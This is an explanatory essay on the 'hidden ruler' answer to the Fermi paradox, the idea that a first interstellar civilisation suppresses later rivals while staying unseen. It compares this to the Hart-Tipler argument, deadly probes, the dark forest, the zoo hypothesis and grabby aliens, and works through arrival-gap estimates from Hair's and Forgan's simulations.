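# Hiding as a strategy for a dominant early civilisation

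## The silent sky and the head start of a first civilisation

The Milky Way is billions of years old and holds more than a hundred billion stars. A spacecraft moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in about a million years, yet nobody has found a trace of any civilisation but our own. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox. Some people conclude that we are alone, while others look for reasons why other civilisations might be hard to notice. One such proposal, the hidden ruler argument, is that the first civilisation to travel between the stars would stop every later one from becoming a rival and keep out of sight while doing so.

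The Fermi paradox takes its name from a lunch at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in the summer of 1950. Enrico Fermi was eating with three fellow physicists, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, when he suddenly asked where everybody was. The others laughed, because they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. Jones later collected letters from all three for *Where Is Everybody?*. York remembered Fermi making a series of estimates, from the number of planets like Earth to the lifetime of a technical civilisation, and concluding that visitors should have reached us long ago and many times over. He remembered less clearly that Fermi had suggested they were absent because travel between stars might be impossible or never worth the effort, or because civilisations might die out before they manage it.

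Nobody at the lunch where Fermi asked about extraterrestrials recalled him doubting that they exist. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, therefore thinks the puzzle is named after the wrong person. The phrase "Fermi's paradox" seems to have appeared in print only in 1977, and Gray traces the reasoning behind it to two later authors, Michael Hart and Frank Tipler.

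### The Hart and Tipler argument

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began with the observation, which he labelled Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. He then considered the ways that could be true even if other civilisations existed.

Hart argued that star travel is feasible. At a tenth of light speed, a ship would take 88 years to reach Sirius, one of the nearest stars. If it ran on nuclear fusion and turned a third of the energy into motion, it would need about nine times its own weight in fuel to speed up and then brake. No law of physics forbids such a voyage, and the travellers could sleep through it or raise children on the way.

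Hart rejected the idea that other civilisations have not had time to reach us, because he thought it required too great a coincidence. He imagined humanity as the first species to set out, sending expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light-years (a light-year is the distance light covers in a year). Each colony later sends out expeditions of its own, so the frontier is roughly the surface of a growing sphere. If nobody pauses between trips, the frontier advances as fast as the ships do, one light-year every ten years, and passes through most of the Galaxy within 650,000 years. If each colony waits about as long as its founders travelled, the time roughly doubles. Hart rounded this up to 2 million years, and the Galaxy, at 10 billion years old, has existed for 5,000 such periods. If lack of time explains Fact A, the first starfaring species took about 5,000 periods to appear,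 and we, the second, appeared less than one period later.

Perhaps other civilisations could come here but prefer not to. Hart objected that any such preference would have to hold for every civilisation, whatever its biology or politics, throughout its history. A people absorbed in spiritual contemplation in 600,000 BC may have lost interest in it by 599,000 BC. So he concluded that "they are not here; therefore they do not exist." This is a good objection to the idea that many independent civilisations all happen to stay at home, but it is much weaker if one civilisation came first and could decide for the rest.

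Hart's travellers were settlers, but in 1980 the mathematical physicist Tipler replaced them with self-copying probes, spacecraft that can build more of themselves. They are also called von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the theory of self-reproducing machines. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (Tipler, 2007) describes a probe that arrives at a star, makes several copies of itself out of asteroid material and launches them towards further stars, where each copy does the same. The sender has to build only one probe. Even if each probe makes just two copies, the first will have more descendants after 37 rounds than the Galaxy has stars, by the usual count of about a hundred billion. How long this takes depends on travel time. Tipler estimated that rockets like ours, which would take 40,000 years to reach the nearest star, could put a probe in every system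 within 100 million years (his 1980 estimate was 300 million). At a tenth of light speed it would take a few million. He assumed that each probe would carry a computer as intelligent as a human being, which he expected to exist within a century or so.

Estimates of how long a civilisation would take to spread across the Galaxy differ by a factor of a hundred or more, but this hardly matters for the puzzle, because even the longest is short compared with Earth's age. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) gives 650,000 years for probes from a single species, the same figure Hart gave for settlers. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) allows 1 million to 100 million years, while Earth has existed for 4.46 billion. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, calculate that a civilisation travelling steadily at a tenth of light speed could have crossed the Galaxy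 4,500 times in Earth's lifetime. They also cite an estimate that 75% of the stars in the Galaxy's habitable zone, the region best suited to complex life, are older than the Sun. If several civilisations have arisen, the gaps between their origins are probably much longer than the time it takes to cross the Galaxy, so the first could have spread everywhere before the second existed.

A first civilisation's reach might extend beyond the Galaxy. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models a wave of probes, or of anything else that spreads and leaves a galaxy without observers like us, moving through an expanding universe. The model's inputs are how often waves start, how fast they travel and the earliest date at which one can begin. Waves that travel at a tenth of light speed and can start from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang would have overrun half the universe by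 now if they arose at a rate of more than about one per million galaxies.

All this makes the timing hard to dispute, but the step from "nobody is here" to "nobody exists" is much weaker, and critics have challenged it in several ways. The engineer Robert Freitas objected that Tipler had simply assumed that other civilisations are sure to send out probes, that some of these probes are near the Sun at present, and that people could not have overlooked them. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that nobody sensible would build machines so dangerous and so hard to control. Tipler's reply is that a species has no more control over its own distant biological descendants. Other researchers have built models in which expansion is uneven and leaves large empty pockets, one of which might contain us. Kipping doubts that this helps the critics much in the case of machines, because it matters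 far less for a probe than for a settler whether a planet is pleasant to live on.

The critics are plainly right that we may have missed signs of another civilisation. Vidal and colleagues call the argument flawed because people have barely begun to look, and they cite work suggesting that we would be unlikely to find artefacts on Earth more than about 4 million years old. Gray makes the same complaint about radio searches. Surveys of much of the sky had covered 0.3 gigahertz of a usable window that runs from 1 to 10 gigahertz, and they typically watched each spot for only minutes. The argument still influenced policy, and Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler's name when he ended NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence in 1981.

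### How a civilisation could give itself away

Astronomers call any observable trace of technology a technosignature. Radio signals are the oldest target and still the easiest way to find Earth. *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far away a twin of our planet could be and still be detected by instruments like ours, including a few that are still planned or under construction.

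| Sign of technology on Earth | Greatest distance for a detection (light-years) |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar, the beams astronomers bounce off planets and asteroids | 12,000 |
| NASA's transmissions to its distant spacecraft | 65 |
| Nitrogen dioxide in the air, much of it from burning fuel | 5.7 |
| Mobile-phone networks | 4.0 |
| City lights | 0.036 |

The nearest star after the Sun is a little over 4 light-years away, and we could not quite detect the phone networks of a second Earth even there. The radar figure is also optimistic, because such beams are narrow and intermittent, and ours have travelled only as many light-years as years have passed since we sent them. A silent sky is therefore weak evidence against civilisations at our own level, but stronger evidence against older and larger ones.

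A planet's atmosphere can also reveal its inhabitants. Each gas absorbs light at particular wavelengths, so a telescope that spreads a planet's light into a spectrum can identify what is in the air. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators, have almost no natural source. Nitrogen dioxide is a more ambiguous clue because it also occurs naturally. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025) adds radioactive fallout and a shortage of heavy hydrogen in water vapour, which could mean that a civilisation is using it as fusion fuel. NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory could look for some of these signs. *Early Exploration of the Scientific Discovery Space for the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (2026) lists possible targets for the telescope, including industrial pollution, greenhouse gases released deliberately to warm a cold planet, and city lights on the night side.

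Waste heat is harder to avoid than transmissions or air pollution, because all the energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat, which leaves as infrared radiation. The extreme case is a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light. From far away, the star would look too faint in visible light and too bright in the infrared.

The last group of signs is engineering large enough to see. A structure passing in front of its star would dim the light in a pattern that a round planet does not produce. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) recommends looking for that pattern together with excess infrared, since a natural cause is less likely to produce both. Probes could also be much closer, and Vidal and colleagues review proposals to look for them on the Moon, in the asteroid belt and on Earth.

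### Some terms from game theory and probability

A civilisation's best strategy towards its neighbours depends on how they will act towards it. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a game as having players, a set of strategies open to each, and payoffs.

A payoff is a number that represents how good one player considers an outcome. It need not be an amount of money. For example, a commuter might assign 2 to getting a seat on the bus, 1 to standing and 0 to missing the bus.

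An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, and going out without an umbrella is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Its expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Carrying the umbrella is a small nuisance and is worth 8 in any weather, so it is the better choice. An unlikely outcome can also decide the choice if it is bad enough. If the chance of rain is only 5%, but there is a laptop in the bag and getting soaked is worth −100, then going without the umbrella has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, which is still less than 8.

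A Nash equilibrium, defined by John Nash in 1950, is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the default answer to what a game means. An equilibrium can be worse for every player than another outcome. If everyone at a concert is standing, anyone who sits down alone sees less, so everyone stays standing, even though they would all see just as well and be more comfortable if they all sat.

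The remaining two terms are prior probability, which is how likely a claim seems before new evidence, and posterior probability, which is how likely it seems afterwards. Suppose someone who has lost her keys thinks it 50% likely that they are in a certain drawer. She glances in and does not see them, but the drawer is so messy that a glance would find them only one time in five if they were there. Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* gives a convenient way to update, which is to multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Her prior odds were 1 to 1. The probability of seeing no keys was 80% if they were in the drawer and 100% if they were not, so the posterior odds are 4 to 5, a probability of about 44%. If she had emptied the drawer and found no keys, the probability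 would have been zero.

Astronomers have done little searching so far, and a search that would have missed most civilisations should only slightly lower the odds that they exist. We would expect silence from an empty galaxy, but also from one whose most powerful inhabitants take care never to be noticed. If silence is equally likely in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and no amount of silence can shift the odds between them. What would the first civilisation to reach the stars do about those that come after it, and could we tell?

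## The argument in six premises, and the ideas it resembles

A first civilisation could treat later ones in many ways. It could ignore them, trade with them, teach them what it knows or rule them openly. Under the hidden ruler argument it does none of these. The argument concerns the first mover, meaning the first civilisation in a region able to travel between stars, and it has six premises:

- P1: One civilisation is far ahead of all others in its region.
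- P2: Later civilisations would become dangerous to it, so stopping them early is better for it than tolerating them.
- P3: It can find them and stop them in time, and it can keep this policy going.
- P4: Being unseen serves it better than being seen.
- P5: It can stay unseen while it does all this.
- P6: What we observe is what such a civilisation would leave for us to observe.

P2 and P3 are about suppression, which means stopping a later civilisation from becoming a rival. The first mover could destroy it, cap its technology or confine it to its own star. In each case it needs a trigger, a stage of development at which it acts. If it acted at the first stone tools, it would interfere with many harmless species, but if it waited for the first starship, it might be too late. P4 and P5 are about concealment, which covers hiding one's existence, location or intentions. A civilisation could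 hide its intentions without hiding its existence.

Nothing in P1 to P3 requires secrecy. A visible ruler might even do better, since a show of strength deters challengers it would otherwise have to fight. P1 and P4 are also in tension, because a civilisation far ahead of everyone else has little to fear from being seen. The usual reply is that the first mover leads only in its own region. It may have no equal within thousands of light-years and still worry about a civilisation that started just as early in another galaxy. The argument therefore needs a first mover that is strong enough to police its neighbours but unsure enough about more distant civilisations to hide.

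P6 only stops the galaxy's silence from being evidence against a hidden ruler, since an empty galaxy would be just as silent. Any positive reason to believe in such a ruler has to come from P1 to P5, which must all be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%.

### Suppression in the open

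The idea that civilisations might police one another came out of the debate over Tipler's self-copying probes. Sagan and Newman described the dangers of such probes in their 1983 reply to Tipler, "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence". *Cosmological thinking* (2010) reports their estimate that a single probe could turn the entire mass of the Galaxy into copies of itself within 2 million years. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) explains that a copying error might produce probes that wipe out their makers' world or ignore every limit on their numbers.

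The case against building them is not very secure. The 2-million-year figure depends on how fast the probes multiply, and according to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate than Tipler had. Copying errors also look manageable. A probe could compute a checksum, a number that changes if its instructions change, and shut down if the number came out wrong. Computers already catch nearly all of their memory errors, which is one reason *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* gives for doubting that mutation is a serious obstacle. And people sometimes build things that everybody recognises as dangerous, as they did with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

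If some species will build the probes anyway, the cautious ones have a reason to do something about it. Accounts of the 1983 paper differ on what they would do. Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, credits Sagan and Newman with the claim that any intelligent race would restrain its own growth and then try to destroy any other life that did not. Kipping credits them only with the claim that some civilisations might build machines to prey on self-copying probes. On Berezin's account, they came close to stating P2. On Kipping's, a civilisation that hunts only runaway machines could be on good terms with every neighbour that has not launched any. Kipping's version is probably closer to what they meant, since the rest of their case was about the danger of the machines.

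It is also doubtful that such hunters would succeed. Kipping cites a 2019 study by the astronomer Duncan Forgan, who found that predators generally do not reduce the number of probes by much. On either account, the police are many civilisations that have separately come to the same view, with no first mover directing them and no particular need to hide.

David Brin, an astronomer and science fiction writer, showed that a single civilisation would be enough to silence the Galaxy. His 1983 paper "The Great Silence" surveyed explanations for the silent sky, including deadly probes, which are self-copying machines that destroy other civilisations. In *Xenology*, a popular essay on the same subject, Brin describes two versions. Some civilisation might release such machines by accident, like the "Berserkers" in Fred Saberhagen's stories. Or, in a variant Brin credits to the physicist and novelist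 Gregory Benford, a paranoid species might send them out on purpose because it wants no competition. The probes multiply until they fill the Galaxy, then bomb the source of any new radio traffic. Benford's variant already contains P2 and P3, with the discovery of radio as the trigger.

Hart objected that most explanations of the silence require every civilisation to make the same choice. Kipping notes that other astronomers have since named this mistake the "monocultural fallacy". The deadly probes explanation avoids it because, as Brin put it, the scenario "need only happen once" to settle conditions throughout the Galaxy. *The 'Great Silence'*, a lecturer's summary of the 1983 paper, supposes that one species in 10,000 is paranoid or xenophobic. Brin's essay uses a figure of a million technological species, which at that rate would include a hundred paranoid or xenophobic ones. Even with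 only 10,000 species, the chance of at least one would be 63%.

In a passage from his 1983 paper that the newsletter Science Frontiers reprints, Brin judged only two of the proposed explanations wholly consistent with both observation and the principle that civilisations will differ unless something forces them to be alike. The two, both of which he found depressing, were deadly probes and "ecological holocaust", in which waves of settlers ruin the worlds they occupy and leave them silent.

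The senders of deadly probes do not need to hide, because the probes kill anyone who could report them. The senders may no longer exist, since the probes would carry on without them. Brin's survey, *The 'Great Silence'*, instead describes hiding by the possible victims, listing fear of such probes among the reasons other species might be careful about leaking radio waves.

Berezin's own proposal also has a single culprit, but one that acts without malice. He defines life by growth and reproduction, which covers both biological species and runaway machines. He then suggests that the first life to reach the stars necessarily eradicates all competition to fuel its own expansion. It need not intend this and "simply won't notice", just as builders clearing a site do not notice the ants. He compares this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking more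 until the resource is gone, and one greedy user can undo everyone else's restraint.

Berezin therefore concludes that we came first. If anyone had come before us, our planet would not be intact and we would not be here to ask the question. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers. The conclusion implies a grim forecast, in which our own form of life would be the one that destroys all the others.

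The word "necessarily" is the weak point. Berezin argues that one reckless machine could fill a whole cluster of galaxies with copies of itself, and that there is no use asking why it would, since "all that matters is that it can." But a first mover is only one civilisation, and what it could do is a poor guide to what it will do. A bad actor becomes likely when there are many actors. A defender could fairly answer that a civilisation spread over many stars contains many actors, but the claim is then about factions and accidents rather than life as such.

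In both Berezin's argument and the hidden ruler argument, the first civilisation decides the fate of the rest. Berezin explains the silent sky by proposing that we are first, whereas the hidden ruler argument explains it by an earlier civilisation that is hiding.

### Hiding where nobody rules

Hiding is central to *The Dark Forest* (2008), the second book of a trilogy by the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin. Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist, suggests that a younger man, Luo Ji, start a new subject called cosmic sociology. She offers him two axioms, that survival is the primary need of a civilisation and that civilisations keep growing while the total matter in the universe stays the same. She adds two ideas, the "chain of suspicion" and the "technological explosion", and leaves him to work out the rest.

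If two civilisations are 50 light-years apart, a question and its answer take a century, and neither side can check whether the other is friendly. Even if both are friendly, each has to wonder whether the other believes it, whether the other believes that it believes this, and so on, in what is called the chain of suspicion. People on Earth can often break the chain by talking, but one exchange per century is not much help. Waiting is not safe either, because technology can advance in sudden leaps. Humans went from the first practical steam engines to spaceflight in about 250 years, so a harmless neighbour could have become dangerous by the time a fleet arrived. Luo Ji concludes that it is safest to destroy any civilisation you find and never let anyone find you. He tests this by broadcasting the position of a distant star, which someone eventually destroys.

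A dark forest is a universe of many civilisations that all hide because any that is found may be destroyed. The name comes from Liu's image of armed hunters moving silently among the trees. The idea appeared earlier in Greg Bear's *The Forge of God* (1987), where a character compares humanity to foolish birds chirping in a tree when the sky is full of hawks. A dark forest can also arise without anyone reasoning as Luo Ji does. If attackers find conspicuous species more easily, the survivors will mostly be quiet ones.

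Hiding makes sense in the dark forest because no civilisation is dominant, which is the reverse of P1. Liu starts from a vast number of civilisations, about as many as there are observable stars, and any of them might be stronger than you. Even the hunters in his story hide from one another. A civilisation that knew it was the strongest could stop hiding, so the dark forest's reasons for hiding do not simply carry over to the hidden ruler.

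Liu shows a hunter at work in the third novel, *Death's End* (2010). An alien called Singer has the humble, repetitive job of reviewing the exposed locations of other civilisations and "cleansing" those worth the trouble. His people treat hiding and cleansing as parts of the same skill. Singer thinks the truly dangerous species are those that show themselves, since creatures without fear would expand and attack without fear.

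Singer's people are the closest thing in Liu's books to a hidden ruler. They destroy possible rivals while staying out of sight. But they are one power among many, and they are at war with one of their own outlying worlds. They also wait to receive a location instead of monitoring young planets. A species could survive indefinitely in the dark forest by staying silent, but silence would not protect it from a ruler whose probes were already orbiting its star.

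### Quiet neighbours who stop nobody

Civilisations could be hard to see even if they neither hide nor harm anyone. In a 1983 paper quoted by Centauri Dreams, Freitas, one of Tipler's early critics, argued that the observations exclude only civilisations with greedy, highly visible technology. Millions of others might exist, including most of those that expand between the stars.

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates how little this inconspicuous expansion would require. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of light speed carries 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, roughly what sunlight delivers in nine hours to a square kilometre of collector at Earth's distance from the Sun. A civilisation that launched one probe a year could send one to each of the roughly 10,000 target stars within 100 light-years in 10,000 years. If each successful probe built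 two or three more from local material, there could be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. None of these steps requires engineering that we could see from afar. Ivliev expects such expansion to be quiet because the machines are small and spread out, and because the civilisation aims to preserve, observe and reduce risk rather than to conquer. The machines he describes have no instructions to stop anyone else.

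Ivliev argues that even quiet probes should have left something in the Solar System or nearby, and that since nobody has found anything, probably no old civilisation of this kind arose within reach. This conclusion relies heavily on a search that has barely started. But the argument is relevant to the hidden ruler, because a civilisation that is quiet only to save resources would leave its debris behind, whereas one that is hiding would have to remove it.

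The zoo hypothesis involves deliberate hiding but no hostility. The astronomer John Ball proposed in 1973 that extraterrestrials know about us and avoid contact so that we can develop naturally, much as a nature reserve keeps visitors away from the animals. He also considered a version in which Earth is a laboratory and we are the experiment, and called it morbid and grotesque. Ivliev finds an earlier form of the general idea in Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of rocket theory, who wondered whether more advanced civilisations regard humanity as not yet ready for contact. According to Kipping, Sagan and Newman also suggested that expanding civilisations may have deliberately bypassed the Solar System because intelligence was evolving here.

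The zoo hypothesis requires every civilisation to leave us alone, and a single dissident group could break that rule by sending us a message or landing on Earth. Kipping reports that critics find the necessary agreement contrived, given the size of the Galaxy and the time light takes to cross it. A civilisation that arose long before the rest would help, because it could set the rule and enforce it on all who came later. But it would then have to turn away would-be visitors, which is already a mild form of suppression.

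The closest relative of the hidden ruler is therefore a zoo hypothesis with a single keeper. The two differ mainly in what happens when younger civilisations become able to escape the keeper's control. Brin's 1983 paper ends with a kindly version, in which an ancient culture has taught its successors to respect young life. It compares the silence to that of a nursery, where adults speak softly so as not to disturb the child. A hidden ruler would also make sure that the younger civilisations never became as strong as it is.

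### A ruler that suppresses and hides

The quiet expansionist model is the fullest statement of the hidden ruler argument. It is an alternative to the "grabby aliens" model that the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues published in 2021. Grabby aliens are loud civilisations that spread as far as they can, visibly change the space they control and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Quiet expansionists spread just as widely, but an astronomer outside their territory would see nothing unusual. Life goes on evolving there, and they step in only to prevent a young civilisation from reaching their own level of technology and power. They could already be in the Solar System and have long experience with species at our stage.

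Critics doubt that any civilisation would have a motive to take so much space and then leave it looking untouched. Defenders suggest several motives, including fear of unknown enemies, the need to hold together a civilisation scattered over many stars, and curiosity about newcomers. Some of these do not fit with suppression. A civilisation that stayed quiet to learn from newcomers, for example, would lose a source of knowledge each time it stopped one. Fear of enemies is the most promising answer, because it gives a civilisation reason both to stay hidden and to prevent new enemies from developing.

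Another doubt is that a single rebel colony building in the open would end the silence. The reply is that a quiet majority could chase the rebels down, just as a large state can usually deal with a handful of revolutionaries. Separate civilisations would not need to agree, because if the first one to expand in a region is quiet, it can impose quiet on everyone who comes later. That region might be a billion light-years across or more, and civilisations beyond it could still be loud. Hart's requirement that every civilisation make the same choice then applies to only one civilisation, although it has to keep making that choice for a very long time.

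Competition with loud civilisations is a harder objection to answer. A civilisation that captured most of a star's light would be detectable, so a quiet one has to use less energy. If more energy allows faster travel, the quiet civilisation expands more slowly and the loud one takes most of the territory. But this may matter little if the frontier depends on small, fast scouts rather than giant structures, or if both kinds can travel close to the physical limit. Nobody has done the engineering that would settle this, so the argument has to assume that staying quiet is only a small disadvantage.

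The table sets the hidden ruler beside the ideas that people most often confuse with it. "First in, last out" is Berezin's proposal.

| Idea | How many powers | Are rivals suppressed? | Does the suppressor hide? | What happens to young life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden ruler | One in each region | Yes, at a chosen trigger | Yes | Develops freely until the trigger |
| Deadly probes | One sender is enough, and it may be long dead | Yes, by destruction | No need, as no victim survives | Dies soon after discovering radio |
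| First in, last out | One, the first to expand | Yes, but as a side effect | No | Disappears without anyone noticing it |
| Dark forest | Many, none of them dominant | Yes, whenever someone finds one | Yes, and so does everyone else | Survives for as long as nobody finds it |
| Zoo | One keeper, or many that agree on a rule | No, though someone must keep other visitors out | Yes, from the young | Enjoys protection |
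| Quiet expansion without suppression | One or more | No | No, it is merely hard to see | Faces no threat |
| Loud expansion | One or more, each in its own region | Yes, because it occupies the space first | No | Never gets started |

The differences in the last column have practical consequences for Earth. We have been sending radio signals into space for about a century, so deadly probes that listen for radio should already have heard us if any are close by. In a dark forest, the danger begins when a hunter learns where we are, which may not have happened yet. A hidden ruler might know all about us and still not act until we were about to leave the Solar System.

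The trigger could even be reaching a particular place. In Arthur C. Clarke's short story "The Sentinel" (1951), explorers on the Moon find an alien device that only a species capable of spaceflight could have reached. Devices on the Moon, at the edge of the Solar System and beside the next star would go off at successively later stages of development.

If the trigger comes late, the Galaxy could contain plenty of young civilisations as noisy as ours. We would probably not have noticed them, since our instruments would miss most of a second Earth's transmissions. A search able to overhear ordinary transmissions from thousands of planets would help to distinguish a ruler with a late trigger, whose subjects should be noisy, from a dark forest, where noisy civilisations should not last long.

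## How far ahead the first civilisation would be

According to P1, one civilisation is far ahead of all others in its region. A lead of a few thousand years would not be enough, because ships need time to reach the places where rivals might arise. The lead is measured from when the first civilisation becomes able to travel between stars to when the second does. If it is shorter than the time needed to cross the region, the second civilisation may already be spreading when the first one's ships reach it.

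If N civilisations arise in the Galaxy at random times over 5 billion years, their dates divide the period into N + 1 intervals with the same average length. The first civilisation therefore leads the second by an average of 5 billion/(N + 1) years, which is about 5 million years for 1,000 civilisations and 500,000 years for 10,000. A ship moving at a tenth of light speed takes a million years to cross the Galaxy, which is roughly 100,000 light-years wide. So the first of 1,000 civilisations would usually have time to spread across the Galaxy and rule it alone before the second arose, but the first of 10,000 usually would not.

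These are averages, and the actual gap depends a good deal on luck. The chance that it exceeds a million years is 82% with 1,000 civilisations and 14% with 10,000. The comparison is also a little too strict, because the first mover only has to reach a rival's star before the rival appears, not cross the whole Galaxy. Two random places in a disc 100,000 light-years across are about 45,000 light-years apart on average, a journey of 450,000 years. The last column of the table uses this figure and assumes the first mover expands without pausing.

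| Civilisations in 5 billion years | Average gap between arrivals (years) | Average number that gain star travel before the first mover's ships reach them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 million | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 5 million | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 9 |

The first mover has roughly a 40% chance of reaching every other civilisation in time if there are 10,000 civilisations, and almost no chance if there are 100,000. Slower ships take proportionally longer, so at 1% of light speed it might not reach them all in time even if there were only 1,000.

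A small number of civilisations therefore supports P1, but it also means the ruler has to stay watchful through long periods when no new civilisation appears. If there are only 100, a new one appears every 50 million years.

### How long the first might be alone

The example assumed that a civilisation is equally likely to arise at any point in the 5 billion years. Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, instead drew random dates from a bell curve, so most civilisations arose around an average date and a few arose much earlier or later. Hair repeated the draw many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, to study the early arrivals. He wanted to know whether the first civilisation could have set an example that all the others followed.

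Duncan Forgan soon repeated Hair's simulation in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011). According to the paper, Hair modelled 100, 1,000 or 10,000 civilisations, arriving on average 13 billion years after the Big Bang (about 800 million years ago), with a standard deviation of 650 million to 1.5 billion years. About two-thirds of arrivals fall within one standard deviation of the average. Hair ran each version 100 times and found that the first civilisation might have the Galaxy to itself for up to 300 million years. That looks more like a typical gap than a maximum, since Forgan's 10,000 runs produced a gap of about 2 billion years.

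If arrival times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 billion years, the average gap between the first two arrivals is about 540 million years for 100 civilisations and about 370 million for 10,000. In the earlier example, the gap for 10,000 civilisations was only 500,000 years, because they arrived at the full rate from the start. Under a bell curve, the rate builds up slowly, so the earliest few arrive far apart.

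So P1 depends less on how many civilisations there are than on how gradually they began to appear, and there is little evidence about that pace. The usual argument for a bell curve, which Forgan also relies on, is the central limit theorem. It implies that if many independent factors add up to determine a date, the dates will roughly follow a bell curve. But this approximation is most reliable near the middle of the curve and can be very poor at the edges, where the first two civilisations are.

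The first civilisation could be older than the Sun, which formed about 4.6 billion years ago. Kipping points to Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old with five planets smaller than Earth. If rocky planets existed when that star formed, and one of them produced a civilisation as fast as Earth did, that civilisation would have appeared about 6.5 billion years ago. Kipping regards this estimate as cautious because Kepler-444 is unlikely to have the oldest rocky planets and Earth is unlikely to have been the fastest to produce a civilisation.

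### One leader or several groups

Forgan's objection to Hair was that a long gap is no use if the second civilisation is too far away. His test multiplies the time between two arrivals by the speed of light and compares the result with the distance between them:

H = (light speed × gap)² − (distance)²

H is positive if a signal from the older civilisation reaches the younger one before it can build a radio telescope, and negative if the younger one develops without having heard anything. Forgan placed civilisations at random in a ring around the Galaxy's centre, between about 23,000 and 29,000 light-years out, and calculated H for each civilisation and the next to arise. He was looking for an unbroken "chain of culture" in which each newcomer learns the rules from its predecessor. H kept switching between positive and negative, which broke the chain repeatedly. The chain also broke in more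 realistic simulations that included the Galaxy's history of star formation. Even in a sparsely populated version, all 30 runs had at least one break.

Forgan's conclusion that some links will break is sound, but his claim that H averages roughly zero is hard to reconcile with his own settings. With 10,000 civilisations and a standard deviation of 1.5 billion years, arrivals are about 380,000 years apart even at the busiest time, while light crosses the whole ring in about 59,000 years. On those figures fewer than one link in ten should break, which suggests a mistake in the units. Even so, a chain of thousands of links would still break somewhere.

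The chain is the wrong test for a hidden ruler, though, because a ruler that survives can deal with each newcomer itself and does not need its rules to pass from one civilisation to the next. Forgan notes that a sufficiently long-lived early civilisation could repair the chain wherever it broke, but considers such a civilisation improbable.

Forgan's later study, *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016), simulated civilisations with limited lifetimes. The earliest civilisation leads a group, and any later one joins if the leader's signal reaches it before it emerges and while both still exist. The rest form groups in the same way. When civilisations lasted 100,000 years on average and their arrival dates had a standard deviation of 100 million years, almost every civilisation was in a group by itself unless there were more than 300 of them. When the standard deviation was 1 million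 years, there were about three groups. With 500 civilisations, a single group formed only if the average lifetime was above about 250,000 years. Forgan concluded that the Galaxy would usually contain several "cliques" and that a single club requires civilisations to last well over a million years and to arise close together.

Hair thought a long gap would help the first civilisation dominate, while Forgan found that it makes a single group less likely. They disagree because the effect of the gap depends on how long civilisations last. A gap of 100 million years gives the first civilisation time to reach every star if it survives, but if civilisations last 100,000 years, it is long dead when the second appears. Forgan says that a single ancient, long-lived civilisation would still fail to unite the Galaxy, but he tested this by making lifetimes more variable rather than by modelling one that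 never dies. Under his rules, if an immortal civilisation's signals had covered the Galaxy before any other arose, every later civilisation would belong to its group.

Forgan's work shows that a head start is of no use unless the civilisation lasts. The hidden ruler argument depends on a civilisation that is both early and extremely durable, and being early is probably the easier condition to meet. Forgan also suggests that if the whole Galaxy followed a single policy, some group had most likely imposed it on the rest. This is a weakness for the zoo hypothesis, but it is a starting assumption of the hidden ruler argument.

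### Loud civilisations and their neighbours

The studies by Hair and Forgan cover only the Galaxy. The "grabby aliens" model covers the whole universe and is the most detailed attempt to estimate how far apart expanding civilisations are. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents the model, which has only three parameters. It assumes that loud civilisations appear at random places and expand at the same speed until they meet.

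The power *n* describes how the chance of a civilisation rises with time. It comes from the hard steps model that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. A hard step is an evolutionary change that would normally take much longer than a planet remains habitable. If a step takes an average of *a* years, the chance of completing it within a much shorter time *t* is about *t*/*a*. For *n* successive hard steps, the chance is proportional to *t*ⁿ. With six hard steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Biologists use the same mathematics for cancer, which typically requires six or seven unlikely mutations in a single cell.

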